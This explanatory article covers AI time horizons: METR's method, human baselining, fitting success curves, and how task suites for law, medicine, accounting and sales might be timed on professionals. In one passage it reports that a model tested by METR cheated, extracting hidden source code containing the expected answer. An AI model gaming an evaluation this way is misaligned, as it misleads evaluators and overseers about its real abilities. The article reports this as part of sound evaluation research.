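# Measuring AI time horizons in law, medicine, accounting and sales: how to build task suites timed on human professionals

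## What is a time horizon, and how is it measured?

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability by how long tasks take skilled people. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out the method and applies it to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The results therefore give little direct information about AI performance in law, medicine, accounting or sales. To get comparable numbers for those professions, researchers first have to work out which parts of the method depend on software.

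Ordinary AI benchmarks report the share of a fixed set of questions that a system gets right. New models reach the top of these tests faster and faster, after which the tests no longer distinguish between models. A score of 60% on one test also has no fixed relation to 60% on another. Kwa and colleagues wanted a single scale covering both GPT-2, a 2019 model whose horizon they put at two seconds, and models that finish hours of human work, so they measured tasks by how long they take people.

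### Tasks and human times

The method starts with a task suite, which is a fixed collection of tasks, with instructions, files and a scoring method, that both people and AI systems attempt. METR writes its tasks so that a newcomer can do them from the materials supplied and a program can check the result. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to infer from examples how one data format maps onto another, then write a script to do the conversion. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 without breaking anything.

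A long task also has to be one piece of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand separate one-hour math problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them and finish in an hour. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

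The March 2025 suite held 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) and take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark, supplied seven research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which take a person between one and 30 seconds, to measure models from before 2023. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks (METR, 2026). METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15, and revised the wording or the human time of 53 others. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31.

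After that revision, the estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, although the models had not changed. METR attributed most of the change to the different tasks and to chance variation between runs, and acknowledged that it had updated its task pool without rigid selection criteria. So even in software, where METR has measured time horizons the longest, the result depends a good deal on who chose the tasks and how.

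Each task needs a human time, meaning the working time a qualified person needs to complete it successfully. To find it, METR pays baseliners: professionals who attempt the task against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. They average about five years of relevant experience. For the 2025 suite they made more than 800 attempts and worked 2,529 hours. Many attempts failed. Of 558 at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded, and METR computes human times from the successes alone. (That choice is open to dispute: ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking the failures into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%.)

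When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Using the geometric mean keeps one slow worker from dominating the result. If nobody attempted or finished the task, a researcher estimates the time. METR had successful human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, so most of the times for those tasks are estimates.

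### The success curve

Next, METR connects an AI model to a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands and returns the results. It runs the pair six to eight times on every task, and each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, METR sets the pass mark at human level. On RE-Bench, the mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

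METR then fits a success curve for each system, relating a task's human time to the chance that the system completes it. The curve is logistic, a falling S-shape when human time runs along a logarithmic axis. Write $t$ for the task's human time, $h$ for the system's 50% time horizon and $s$ for the slope:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s\,\log_2(h/t)}}$$

The quantity $s\,\log_2(h/t)$ is the log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The log-odds fall by the slope $s$ each time human time doubles. When $t$ equals $h$, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is one half, which is why $h$ is the 50% horizon. Fitting the curve means finding the values of $h$ and $s$ that make the observed successes and failures most probable. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

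Turning the formula round gives the horizon at any other success rate $q$:

$$t_q = h \cdot 2^{-\ln\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/s}$$

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of five hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon lies 2.3 halvings below five hours. Halving 2.3 times is the same as dividing by about five, and the answer is one hour. The whole curve for this imaginary system looks like this:

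| Human time of the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2.5 hours | 65% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 35% |
| 20 hours | 23% |

The gap between the two horizons is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Those ratios correspond to slopes of roughly 0.54 to 0.69 per doubling of task length.

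Slopes from other sources may need converting to the same logarithm base. A March 2026 METR note on its statistical model uses natural logarithms, which give the same curve a slope of 0.87. Putting 0.6 into that note's formula without converting it would give an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, half the correct value.

Two numbers determine the whole curve, so failures on very short tasks affect the estimate for very long ones. In the METR note's example, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When the analyst altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though its record had improved. The few real failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable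 curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

METR calculates its error bars by randomly resampling task families, tasks and runs thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. The resulting intervals are wide. On Time Horizon 1.1, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of five hours and 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from just under three hours to just over twelve. It therefore makes little sense to rank two models whose horizons differ by 10 or 20%.

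The growth rate is much steadier than the horizons themselves. All models face the same tasks, so a batch that happens to be easy raises every horizon together and barely changes the trend. ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

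### Human time as a stand-in for difficulty

The formula above is adapted, with one large change, from item-response theory, a family of statistical methods that exam designers use. Suppose a hundred students answer fifty questions, and nobody knows which questions are hard or which students are strong. Item-response theory estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability together, from the table of right and wrong answers. It rates a question as harder when strong students miss it, and a student as stronger when they get hard questions right. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the student's ability minus the question's difficulty.

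In METR's version, the AI systems are the students and the tasks are the questions. METR sets each task's difficulty beforehand, as the logarithm of the human time, instead of estimating it from the answers. This lets the result be expressed in hours, whereas a standard item-response score is a number on an arbitrary scale. But it relies on the substantial assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, and that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty anywhere on the scale.

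*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It used item-response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from the AI results, and compared difficulty with human time using a flexible curve instead of the straight line. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

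Fithian recommends publishing such a check alongside any horizon, especially for new suites. It bears on construct validity, which is whether a number measures what people take it to measure. In software, human completion time passes the check reasonably well outside that flat stretch, but whether it would pass in other professions has to be tested separately.

### Where the measurements stand

On the Time Horizon 1.1 task suite, METR estimates a horizon of under four minutes for GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about three and a half hours for GPT-5. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, the larger Time Horizon 1.1 suite gave a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months. By May 2026 the best models could complete nearly all the tasks in that suite, and METR warned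 that measurements above 16 hours on it were unreliable.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that exponential improvement continued on tasks whose results a program can check.

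Results were weaker on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. But Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to verify, and much professional work is hard to verify.

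### Common misreadings

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs for the task, not the time an AI system spends working alone. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error.

A manager whose AI system has a five-hour horizon also cannot hand over every task that takes less than five hours. The system in the worked example fails one in five of the one-hour tasks, and somebody has to find out which ones. In a clarification for METR, one of the method's main authors notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot. Extending the example's curve to 98% gives a horizon of about three minutes, but even that figure deserves little trust because METR has far too few tasks to measure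 horizons at such high reliability. The same author warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work automated, because although the system may need help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

A model that succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks may succeed every time at some and fail every time at others. METR found this pattern in GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Compared with an even chance on every task, this is better for users if they can recognise the kinds of task the model fails, and worse if they can't, because running the model again won't help with a task it always fails.

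The person in the definition is a newcomer to the project, or a "low-context worker". METR's baseliners are skilled but have never seen the project before, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take the person who normally does it between seven and 24 minutes. The AI systems' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

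A time horizon applies only to the kind of tasks it was measured on, so a software horizon is not an estimate of a legal or medical one. When METR applied the same method to other domains, it found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

### Why software came first, and what other professions must replace

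Software suits this method unusually well, above all because a program can grade another program. METR's evaluation of a single model takes about a thousand runs, which is practical because scoring is automatic. If a senior lawyer had to spend half an hour reading each result, grading would take 500 hours for each model. METR could also recruit skilled baseliners, since experienced programmers take contract work and can do it remotely. Their tasks fit in a folder of files that METR can write itself or take from public code, with no confidential client or patient information to protect.

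Automatic scoring can mislead even here. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The resulting horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the runs with cheating. Automatic scoring can also overrate work done without cheating. In follow-up research, METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of letting a program check it. Kwa and colleagues had already found that AI systems did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those set in a changing environment, than on other tasks that took humans equally long, although performance on both improved at a similar pace.

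A suite for lawyers, doctors, accountants or salespeople can use the same logistic curve and arithmetic. It needs a different source of tasks and stricter rules for selecting them than METR had, because adding 58 tasks changed METR's results so much. Baseliners have to be qualified in the profession and work from realistic case files that don't reveal anyone's private information. The suite also has to drop almost all automatic scoring, because a program can't run a contract or a treatment plan to check whether it works.

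## Do longer tasks defeat AI outside software?

A time horizon makes sense only if AI systems fail more often on tasks that take people longer. If a system passed 60% of ten-minute contract reviews and 58% of ten-hour ones, its 50% time horizon would depend almost entirely on extrapolating a nearly flat line. In software, success rates fall steeply enough to avoid this problem. The broadest evidence for law, medicine, accounting and sales comes from a 2026 MIT survey, whose success curves are so flat that METR's rule would exclude them. But the survey used people's estimates of task length and gave the AI systems short written prompts, and both choices could have flattened the curves.

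### METR's minimum slope

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended METR's method beyond its own task suite. It used nine existing benchmarks for which METR could estimate human times and find public scores for many AI systems. They included science questions, competition mathematics, operating a computer and driving a Tesla, but none covered the professions. When METR's preliminary results appeared online as *Cross-domain time horizon*, one commenter complained that white-collar work was still missing, naming lawyers, doctors, accountants and sales.

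Where a benchmark had results for individual tasks or difficulty groups, METR estimated each system's slope and set a minimum of 0.25 per doubling of human time. At that slope, the odds of failure rise by 28% with each doubling, compared with 82% at 0.6, METR's average for software. If more than half of the systems on a benchmark fell below that minimum, METR considered a horizon meaningless there and left the benchmark out of its main analysis. Some cut-off is necessary, but this one is a rule of thumb.

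In benchmarks that ask questions about videos, success was too weakly related to video length to estimate a time horizon. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 82% on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its score would fall to 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, but the longest videos last about an hour. One difficulty is that a video's length isn't the time a person needs to answer a question about it. *Cross-domain time horizon* estimates that a person with a searchable transcript could answer one question about a video of at least half an hour in about three minutes. METR also tried a benchmark that records how much of each video bears on the question, but success still fell by less than one percentage point for each doubling of that amount. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer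 than a question about a short one.

Price was no better at predicting AI success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with a price attached to each, OpenAI's o1 model did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. Price ought to track working hours reasonably well, and METR (2026) still could not explain the result six months later. This matters for legal and accounting suites, whose builders may be tempted to use fees instead of timing people.

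The link between task length and AI failure can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the time humans needed seemed to predict the failures of GPT-4 Turbo but not those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once a system gets nearly everything right, its remaining failures may come from faulty questions rather than long ones.

For benchmarks that published only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 to estimate the horizon. In a profession whose slope nobody has measured, this assumption can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose an AI system passes 60% of a set of legal tasks that each take two hours. Its 50% horizon is a little over three hours if the slope is 0.6, but about 65 hours if the slope is 0.08.

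### The MIT survey

The MIT survey found a slope of 0.08 across all the jobs it covered. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the MIT FutureTech group set out to learn which of two patterns of AI improvement fits ordinary work. If success falls steeply with task length, a slightly better model suddenly masters tasks of a length that earlier models nearly always failed, like a wave crashing over them. If the curve is flat, success rises gradually at every length, like a tide.

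The study started with 18,786 task descriptions from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It kept the 11,768 tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would cut a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed for an answer. The results published in July 2026 cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example in no more than 700 words. The pool ranged from small open models released in 2023 to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so even its strongest models are now more than a year old.

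The raters were US residents with at least six months' experience in the occupation, whom the researchers recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants. Each rater first confirmed that the example was realistic and representative, then scored five answers without knowing that AI had written them. Raters also estimated how long the task would take a person. The 1–9 scale asked how a manager would view the answer:

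| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful; needs substantial or complete rework |
| 4–6 | Useful after editing |
| 7 | Usable without edits, at the minimum acceptable standard |
| 8 | Usable without edits, as good as an average worker's |
| 9 | Usable without edits, better than an average worker's |

Mertens and colleagues had 60,845 ratings after discarding and replacing about 43% of the data for poor quality. Sixty percent were 7 or higher, half were 8 or higher, and 27% were 9. The median human time was two hours and 45 minutes.

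The survey groups occupations into broad families, putting lawyers with paralegals, doctors with nurses and technicians, and accountants in business and financial operations. Mertens and colleagues report the change in log-odds for each tenfold increase in human time. Dividing that change by 3.32, the number of doublings in a tenfold increase, and reversing the sign gives a slope that can be compared with METR's minimum of 0.25.

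| Job family | Ratings | Scored 7 or higher | Change in log-odds per tenfold increase (standard error) | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | +0.07 (0.20) | −0.02 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5,235 | 64.9% | −0.06 (0.07) | 0.02 |
| Sales and related | 2,965 | 62.6% | −0.18 (0.08) | 0.05 |
| Business and financial operations | 5,925 | 55.6% | −0.18 (0.06) | 0.05 |
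| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | −0.29 (0.06) | 0.09 |
| Personal care and service (steepest) | 1,770 | 65.5% | −0.39 (0.11) | 0.12 |
| All jobs | 60,845 | 60.0% | −0.27 (0.02) | 0.08 |

In law, answers to longer tasks did slightly better, and in healthcare slightly worse, but neither slope differs detectably from zero. In sales and in business and finance, success falls by about four percentage points for each tenfold increase in task length. The steepest slope in any family is less than half of METR's minimum slope.

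Sampling error is too small to explain the gap. The legal estimate is the least certain of the four professions', because its 600 ratings cover only about 120 examples, but the upper end of its 95% interval is still only a slope of 0.10 per doubling. No other family's interval reaches 0.25. The table pools all 41 models, whereas METR's rule applies to individual models, and pooling weak and strong models can flatten a curve. But Mertens and colleagues also fitted each model separately, and even the steeper curves were much flatter than those from METR's data.

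### A horizon on a nearly flat curve

The survey's curve for all jobs shows what goes wrong when somebody calculates a horizon anyway. With $T$ for human time in minutes, it is

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = 1.02 - 0.27\,\log_{10} T$$

The paper doesn't give the unit of time beside the equation, but only minutes fit the results. Entering the median task length as 165 minutes gives a success rate of 60%, which matches the observed average, while entering it as 2.75 hours gives 71%.

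At 50% success the log-odds are zero, so $\log_{10} T$ is 1.02 divided by 0.27, or 3.78, and the horizon is about 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. At 80% the log-odds are 1.39, so $\log_{10} T$ is −1.36 and the horizon is about three seconds. The 50% horizon is thus more than 100,000 times the 80% horizon. In software, the ratio was four to six in Kwa and colleagues' results and about ten for Claude Opus 4.6. The 100-hour and three-second horizons are both at or beyond the edge of the data. Nine in ten ratings are for tasks of 25 hours or less, and only about one in a hundred is for a task shorter than six minutes.

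The success rates themselves are unremarkable. Here they are next to a curve with METR's software slope of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of five hours:

| Human time | All jobs in the MIT survey | Curve with a slope of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 40% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 14% |

A small change in scoring can move the horizon a lot when the curve is this flat. Adding 0.1 to the 1.02 in the equation raises success rates by about 2.4 percentage points, and slightly more generous raters could easily produce that increase. The 50% horizon then more than doubles, from 100 hours to about 235. On the steeper curve, the same change lengthens the horizon by only 12%.

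Doubling times have the same problem. For the best models of each period, Mertens and colleagues calculated that the length of task completed at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which appears faster than METR's software trend. A doubling time is the slope per doubling of task length divided by the yearly gain in log-odds. These models had a slope of 0.093 and gained 0.41 a year, which gives 0.23 years, or 2.7 months. With a slope of 0.6, the same yearly gain would give a doubling time of nearly 18 months. Measured in log-odds, progress on METR's software tasks was about four times as fast as progress on the survey's tasks. Mertens and colleagues recognise the problem and prefer to describe progress by the change in success rates.

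### Why is the curve so flat?

Mertens and colleagues tested whether METR's curves are steeper only because its suite includes tasks that take people a few seconds. When they removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the drop in log-odds of success for each tenfold increase in task length barely changed, from 1.08 to 0.99. Other possible causes are harder to rule out.

Random errors in the reported times flatten the curve, because they put some short tasks among the long ones and some long tasks among the short ones. The researchers tested how much error it would take to produce their slope of 0.27. They started from the slope of 1.08 they had found in METR's data and added random errors to their own raters' times. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the median error was a factor of 5.5, which they call "implausibly large".

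That calculation is too reassuring because it adds errors to the raters' times, which already contain the raters' own errors. The simulated times are therefore far more spread out than the reported ones. The reported times run from half an hour at the 10th percentile to 25 hours at the 90th, and if some of that spread is error, the true times lie closer together. By the standard formula, the observed slope is the true slope multiplied by the share of the variance in the logarithms of the reported times that comes from real differences between tasks. For a slope of 1.08 to shrink to 0.27, error must account for three quarters of that variance. Given the spread in the survey, that requires a typical error of about 2.4-fold, less than half the researchers' figure.

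Errors of roughly that size are common. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), 80% of researchers' estimates fell within a factor of four of the times people later recorded, which implies a typical error of about a factor of two. If the MIT raters estimated equally well, the true slope across all jobs would be about 0.15 per doubling, nearly twice the published figure but still under METR's minimum. A typical error of a factor of 2.3 would raise the slope to 0.25. The raters' errors could well have been that large, because they had only a short description of each task and nearly all of them gave their estimate after reading the AI systems' answers, but only timing people at work would show whether they were.

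The survey's prompts were short and self-contained, and two examples show how little the models' work grew with the human time. In a five-minute task, the model writes three restaurant bills with two tax rates, a gift card and a shared plate of calamari. One answer failed because it split the price of the calamari wrongly. In a one-week task, the model designs a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, two sites and a union. A person would presumably spend much of that week talking to managers and revising drafts, but the model only has to describe a design in a few hundred words.

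The five-minute task has a right answer, so any mistake is visible, whereas a sensible outline is enough for the one-week task. METR's explanation for the video benchmarks also applies here: the prompt and the answer stay about the same size however long the task is supposed to take. This probably explains much of the flat curve. It also limits what we can learn from the survey about a lawyer's week on a case file, since the models never opened a file, used software or asked anyone a question.

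Mertens and colleagues point out that the 700-word limit on answers should hurt the answers to long tasks most, which would make the curve steeper. They add that the limit rarely mattered, because 84% of answers stayed below 600 words. But the models were given the limit before they wrote, so they might have written more without it. A short answer also leaves a rater less to find fault with. If raters judged outlines by the standard of an outline and not of the finished work, the limit would have flattened the curve. The survey can't separate this flattening from the steepening.

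A low pass mark doesn't explain the shallow slope. When Mertens and colleagues counted only scores of 8 or higher as successes, the slope stayed at 0.08 per doubling of task length, and when they counted only 9s it fell to 0.06. Mistakes that raters missed are a more serious worry. One person scored each example's answers, without an answer key, and checking a week's worth of work properly can take hours. If raters overlooked more mistakes in answers to long tasks, real success falls faster than the ratings suggest, and raising the pass mark on the same ratings won't reveal it. Scoring can also exaggerate the slope. If answers must meet every criterion to pass, success can fall with task length simply because longer tasks have more criteria.

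Mertens and colleagues find a real difference between kinds of work the most promising explanation. METR's tasks often have one correct result, and a single wrong step can ruin it. In the researchers' mathematical account, the slope depends on how quickly the number of steps that must all go right grows with a task's length. A long search for a bug may contain dozens of such steps, while a sales plan with one weak paragraph may still be good enough to use.

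The survey's results count against differences in the work as the main explanation. If the work were the main reason, computer jobs should also have a steep curve in the survey, but their slope is only 0.09, about a seventh of METR's average for software. The comparison is loose because this job family covers more than programming (in one example, an administrator plans a training session for 25 staff). Still, if the survey's method produces a nearly flat curve even for computer jobs, its flat curves for law and medicine are weak evidence that task length doesn't matter there.

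Records of actual AI use point to a somewhat steeper curve. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an analysis of conversations from November 2025. Among requests that businesses sent through their own software, success fell from about 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. If typical tasks in the two groups take half an hour and eight hours, the slope is about 0.15 per doubling of task length. The fitted line crossed 50% at three and a half hours. Among people using the Claude website, success fell much more slowly, and Anthropic extended the line to estimate a 50% point of about 19 hours. METR's figure for the same model was two hours.

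Anthropic gives two reasons for the difference. Users break big jobs into smaller steps and correct the model along the way, and they bring it tasks they expect it to succeed at. Claude estimated both whether each conversation succeeded and how long the work would take a human, so this analysis has the same weakness as the MIT survey.

Neither source timed people doing the tasks. Nobody yet knows how steeply AI success falls as legal, medical, accounting or sales tasks get longer, when length is measured by timing people who work from full case files. A team building a suite of such tasks should therefore measure the slope rather than assume it, and plan for the possibility that it is too flat to estimate a time horizon from.

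### How to check a suite

Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen offer a checklist for any measure that converts AI ability into an everyday unit such as hours. It has five questions:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work well enough that solving them shows the ability in question?
2. Do one ability score for each AI system and one difficulty score for each task describe the results well?
3. Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and did somebody measure it well?
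4. Does human time predict which tasks AI systems fail?
5. Does an equal increase in human time mean an equal increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

They take the first three for granted in METR's suite and test the last two. The MIT survey does well on part of the first question, since experienced workers recognised its thousands of tasks as realistic, but badly on the third and fourth. The fifth is barely relevant when human time predicts so little.

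The second question deserves more attention in the professions than it has had. A model might draft contracts very well but invent case citations, and a single score for legal ability would hide this. Even METR's software results show some of this problem. If a model's chance of success depended only on a task's length, its runs at a task would all pass or all fail about 60% of the time. They do so 83% of the time, so something else about each pairing of model and task also matters.

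For the fourth and fifth questions, Fithian and Nguyen propose two plots. One plots each task's estimated difficulty for AI against human time and draws a flexible curve through the points. It also includes a straight reference line with the slope at which human time would explain exactly half of the variation in difficulty. If the curve is at least as steep as the line, human time is a good predictor of difficulty. If the curve is flat and the points are widely scattered, either nothing predicts difficulty well or something other than time would predict it better, which for legal work might be the number of documents in the file.

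The other plot has one line for each of several task lengths, measured by how long humans take and ranging from 15 seconds to 16 hours in METR's case. Each line shows how the success rate at that length rose from one model to the next. The farther apart the lines are, the more task length affects success. Where the gaps differ in size, doubling the horizon represents more progress in one part of the range than in another.

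Both plots show the flat stretch that Fithian and Nguyen found in METR's suite between about two and 30 minutes, where difficulty is level. On the second plot, the lines for four and 15 minutes run close together. Professional suites could easily have the same problem, because many medical appointments and sales calls last between two and 30 minutes. If difficulty is level for them too, a suite made up of them couldn't be used to estimate a time horizon, even if one with tasks lasting several days could. Fithian and Nguyen also see no reason to expect the relation between length and difficulty found in tasks of up to 30 hours to continue in longer ones.

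### What to report when the slope is flat

The simplest alternative is the success rate at a few fixed lengths, which is also what Mertens and colleagues prefer. Their equation for the best models of each period gives these figures:

| Human time | Models of spring 2024 | Models of summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 67% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 61% | 72% |
| 8 hours | 54% | 67% |

Success rose by ten points or more at every task length in about 15 months, and an eight-hour task is only somewhat riskier to hand over than a ten-minute one. Slightly more generous ratings would raise each figure by two or three points without changing the overall pattern. Mertens and colleagues also express the trend as the time it takes for the failure rate to halve, which was between 2.2 and 2.8 years depending on task length. Success rates depend on the mix of tasks at each length, so a suite needs enough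 tasks in every length band to keep one unusual group from determining the result.

Researchers who want one number for each model can use the ability score from item-response theory, which doesn't require human times. Fithian and Nguyen calculated these scores for the models in METR's suite. After rescaling, the scores had a squared correlation of 0.996 with METR's horizons. This lends some support to *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 critique which argues that horizons may add little to plain accuracy. In software, horizons at least give readers a familiar unit, but where success rates barely change with task length, a horizon in hours is misleading.

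METR likewise advises reporting percentage scores when task length predicts difficulty poorly, and suggests that the speed of the work or the gain in worker productivity may matter more in such fields. Developers of a professional suite could decide before testing any model when they will report a horizon. They would always publish the slope with its margin of error, but would quote a horizon only if the slope meets a stated minimum and the curve crosses 50% within the range of task lengths that people completed in timed conditions. For a profession that fails either condition, they would publish success rates by task length.

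## Which suites of professional work exist, and do they time people?

Several task suites give AI systems whole professional assignments with files attached, instead of the MIT survey's short prompts. Outside software, though, there appears to be no suite that clearly has stopwatch times for most of its tasks from independent professionals, meaning professionals who neither wrote nor reviewed the task. APEX-Agents has such times for a fifth of its tasks. A 2026 paper gives a professional's time for every public task in OpenAI's GDPval, but it is unclear whether anyone timed the work. Other suites rely mostly on estimates, usually from the people who wrote the tasks.

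### The assignments

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, with about five occupations from each, chosen for having the largest total wages among those that are mostly digital. The list includes lawyers, accountants, several kinds of salespeople and nurses, but no doctors.

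GDPval's task writers had 14 years' experience on average and based the tasks on their own work. For each task, they supplied a request, any files it needed and the finished product. The AI system receives the request and files and returns a product of the same kind, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. Another professional in that occupation then compares the two products without knowing which is which, a method called pairwise comparison. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. OpenAI has published the requests and files for 220 tasks, five per occupation. GDPval leaves out work that requires proprietary software, identifiable personal information or talking to people, so it misses much of what nurses and salespeople do.

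The tasks in *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) are closer to the way a colleague hands over work. The suite has 50 healthcare tasks and 80 finance tasks from the data company Surge AI, written by professionals with first-hand experience of the work. Many of the healthcare tasks concern insurance claims, pharmacy or compliance. The AI system gets a brief request and a folder of files, some of them irrelevant or out of date. It has to work out what the job is without asking questions, and the request may rest on a mistake, such as a diagnosis that the chart doesn't support. A model judge (an AI system used for grading) then checks the work against a rubric, a list of criteria that experts wrote for that task. The work must meet every criterion to count as a success, which is called a strict pass.

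Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, built APEX-Agents from simulated projects. Teams of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers spent five to ten days on each of 33 projects, with one person playing the client (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*). Each project contains 166 files on average. The experts then wrote 480 tasks that draw on those files, 160 for each profession. The AI system gets a single instruction and the project's files, mail, calendar and other office software. In 422 of the tasks it only has to reply with a message, and in the other 58 it must create or edit a file. Each rubric has about four criteria, and the work must meet them all. The experts could try draft tasks on leading models and revise them, so the suite probably leans towards work that was hard for the models of late 2025.

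Finley and colleagues also describe two older suites. Mercor's original APEX uses expert rubrics to grade 400 cases, 100 each from investment banking, consulting, law at large firms and primary care. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects. The best score they cite for it is an automation rate of 2.5%, from a 2025 paper, which is weak evidence about current models.

New suites appear every few months. *ShellBench* (2026) lists several, including AutomationBench, with 600 business workflows in simulated apps, and Workspace-Bench, with 388 tasks set in large folders of professional files.

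### Where the human times come from

GDPval's task writers reported how long each task takes in real life, and reviewers from the same occupation corrected times that looked wrong. For the 220 public tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues use a mean of 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, to calculate how much time AI could save. Their summary statistics for the same tasks give a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of 5 hours. The two means may average different people's estimates, but the 40% gap is still a reason not to treat either as a measurement.

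*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) uses a second set of times for those 220 tasks. The data company Snorkel AI supplied these times, along with the work of one professional per task who did not use AI. Each time is divided into reading the request, using the files, doing the work and checking it. The median is 2.34 hours, less than half of GDPval's. The paper describes the times as "recorded" in the main text but as estimates of expected effort in an appendix, and it doesn't explain how they were obtained. If the professionals were actually timed, GDPval's public tasks are the exception to the general lack of timing, although with only one unaided person per task.

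The choice between the two sets of times would change the time horizon, because dividing every human time by 2.1 also divides the horizon by 2.1. At the pace METR measured in software, that difference equals nearly five months of AI progress.

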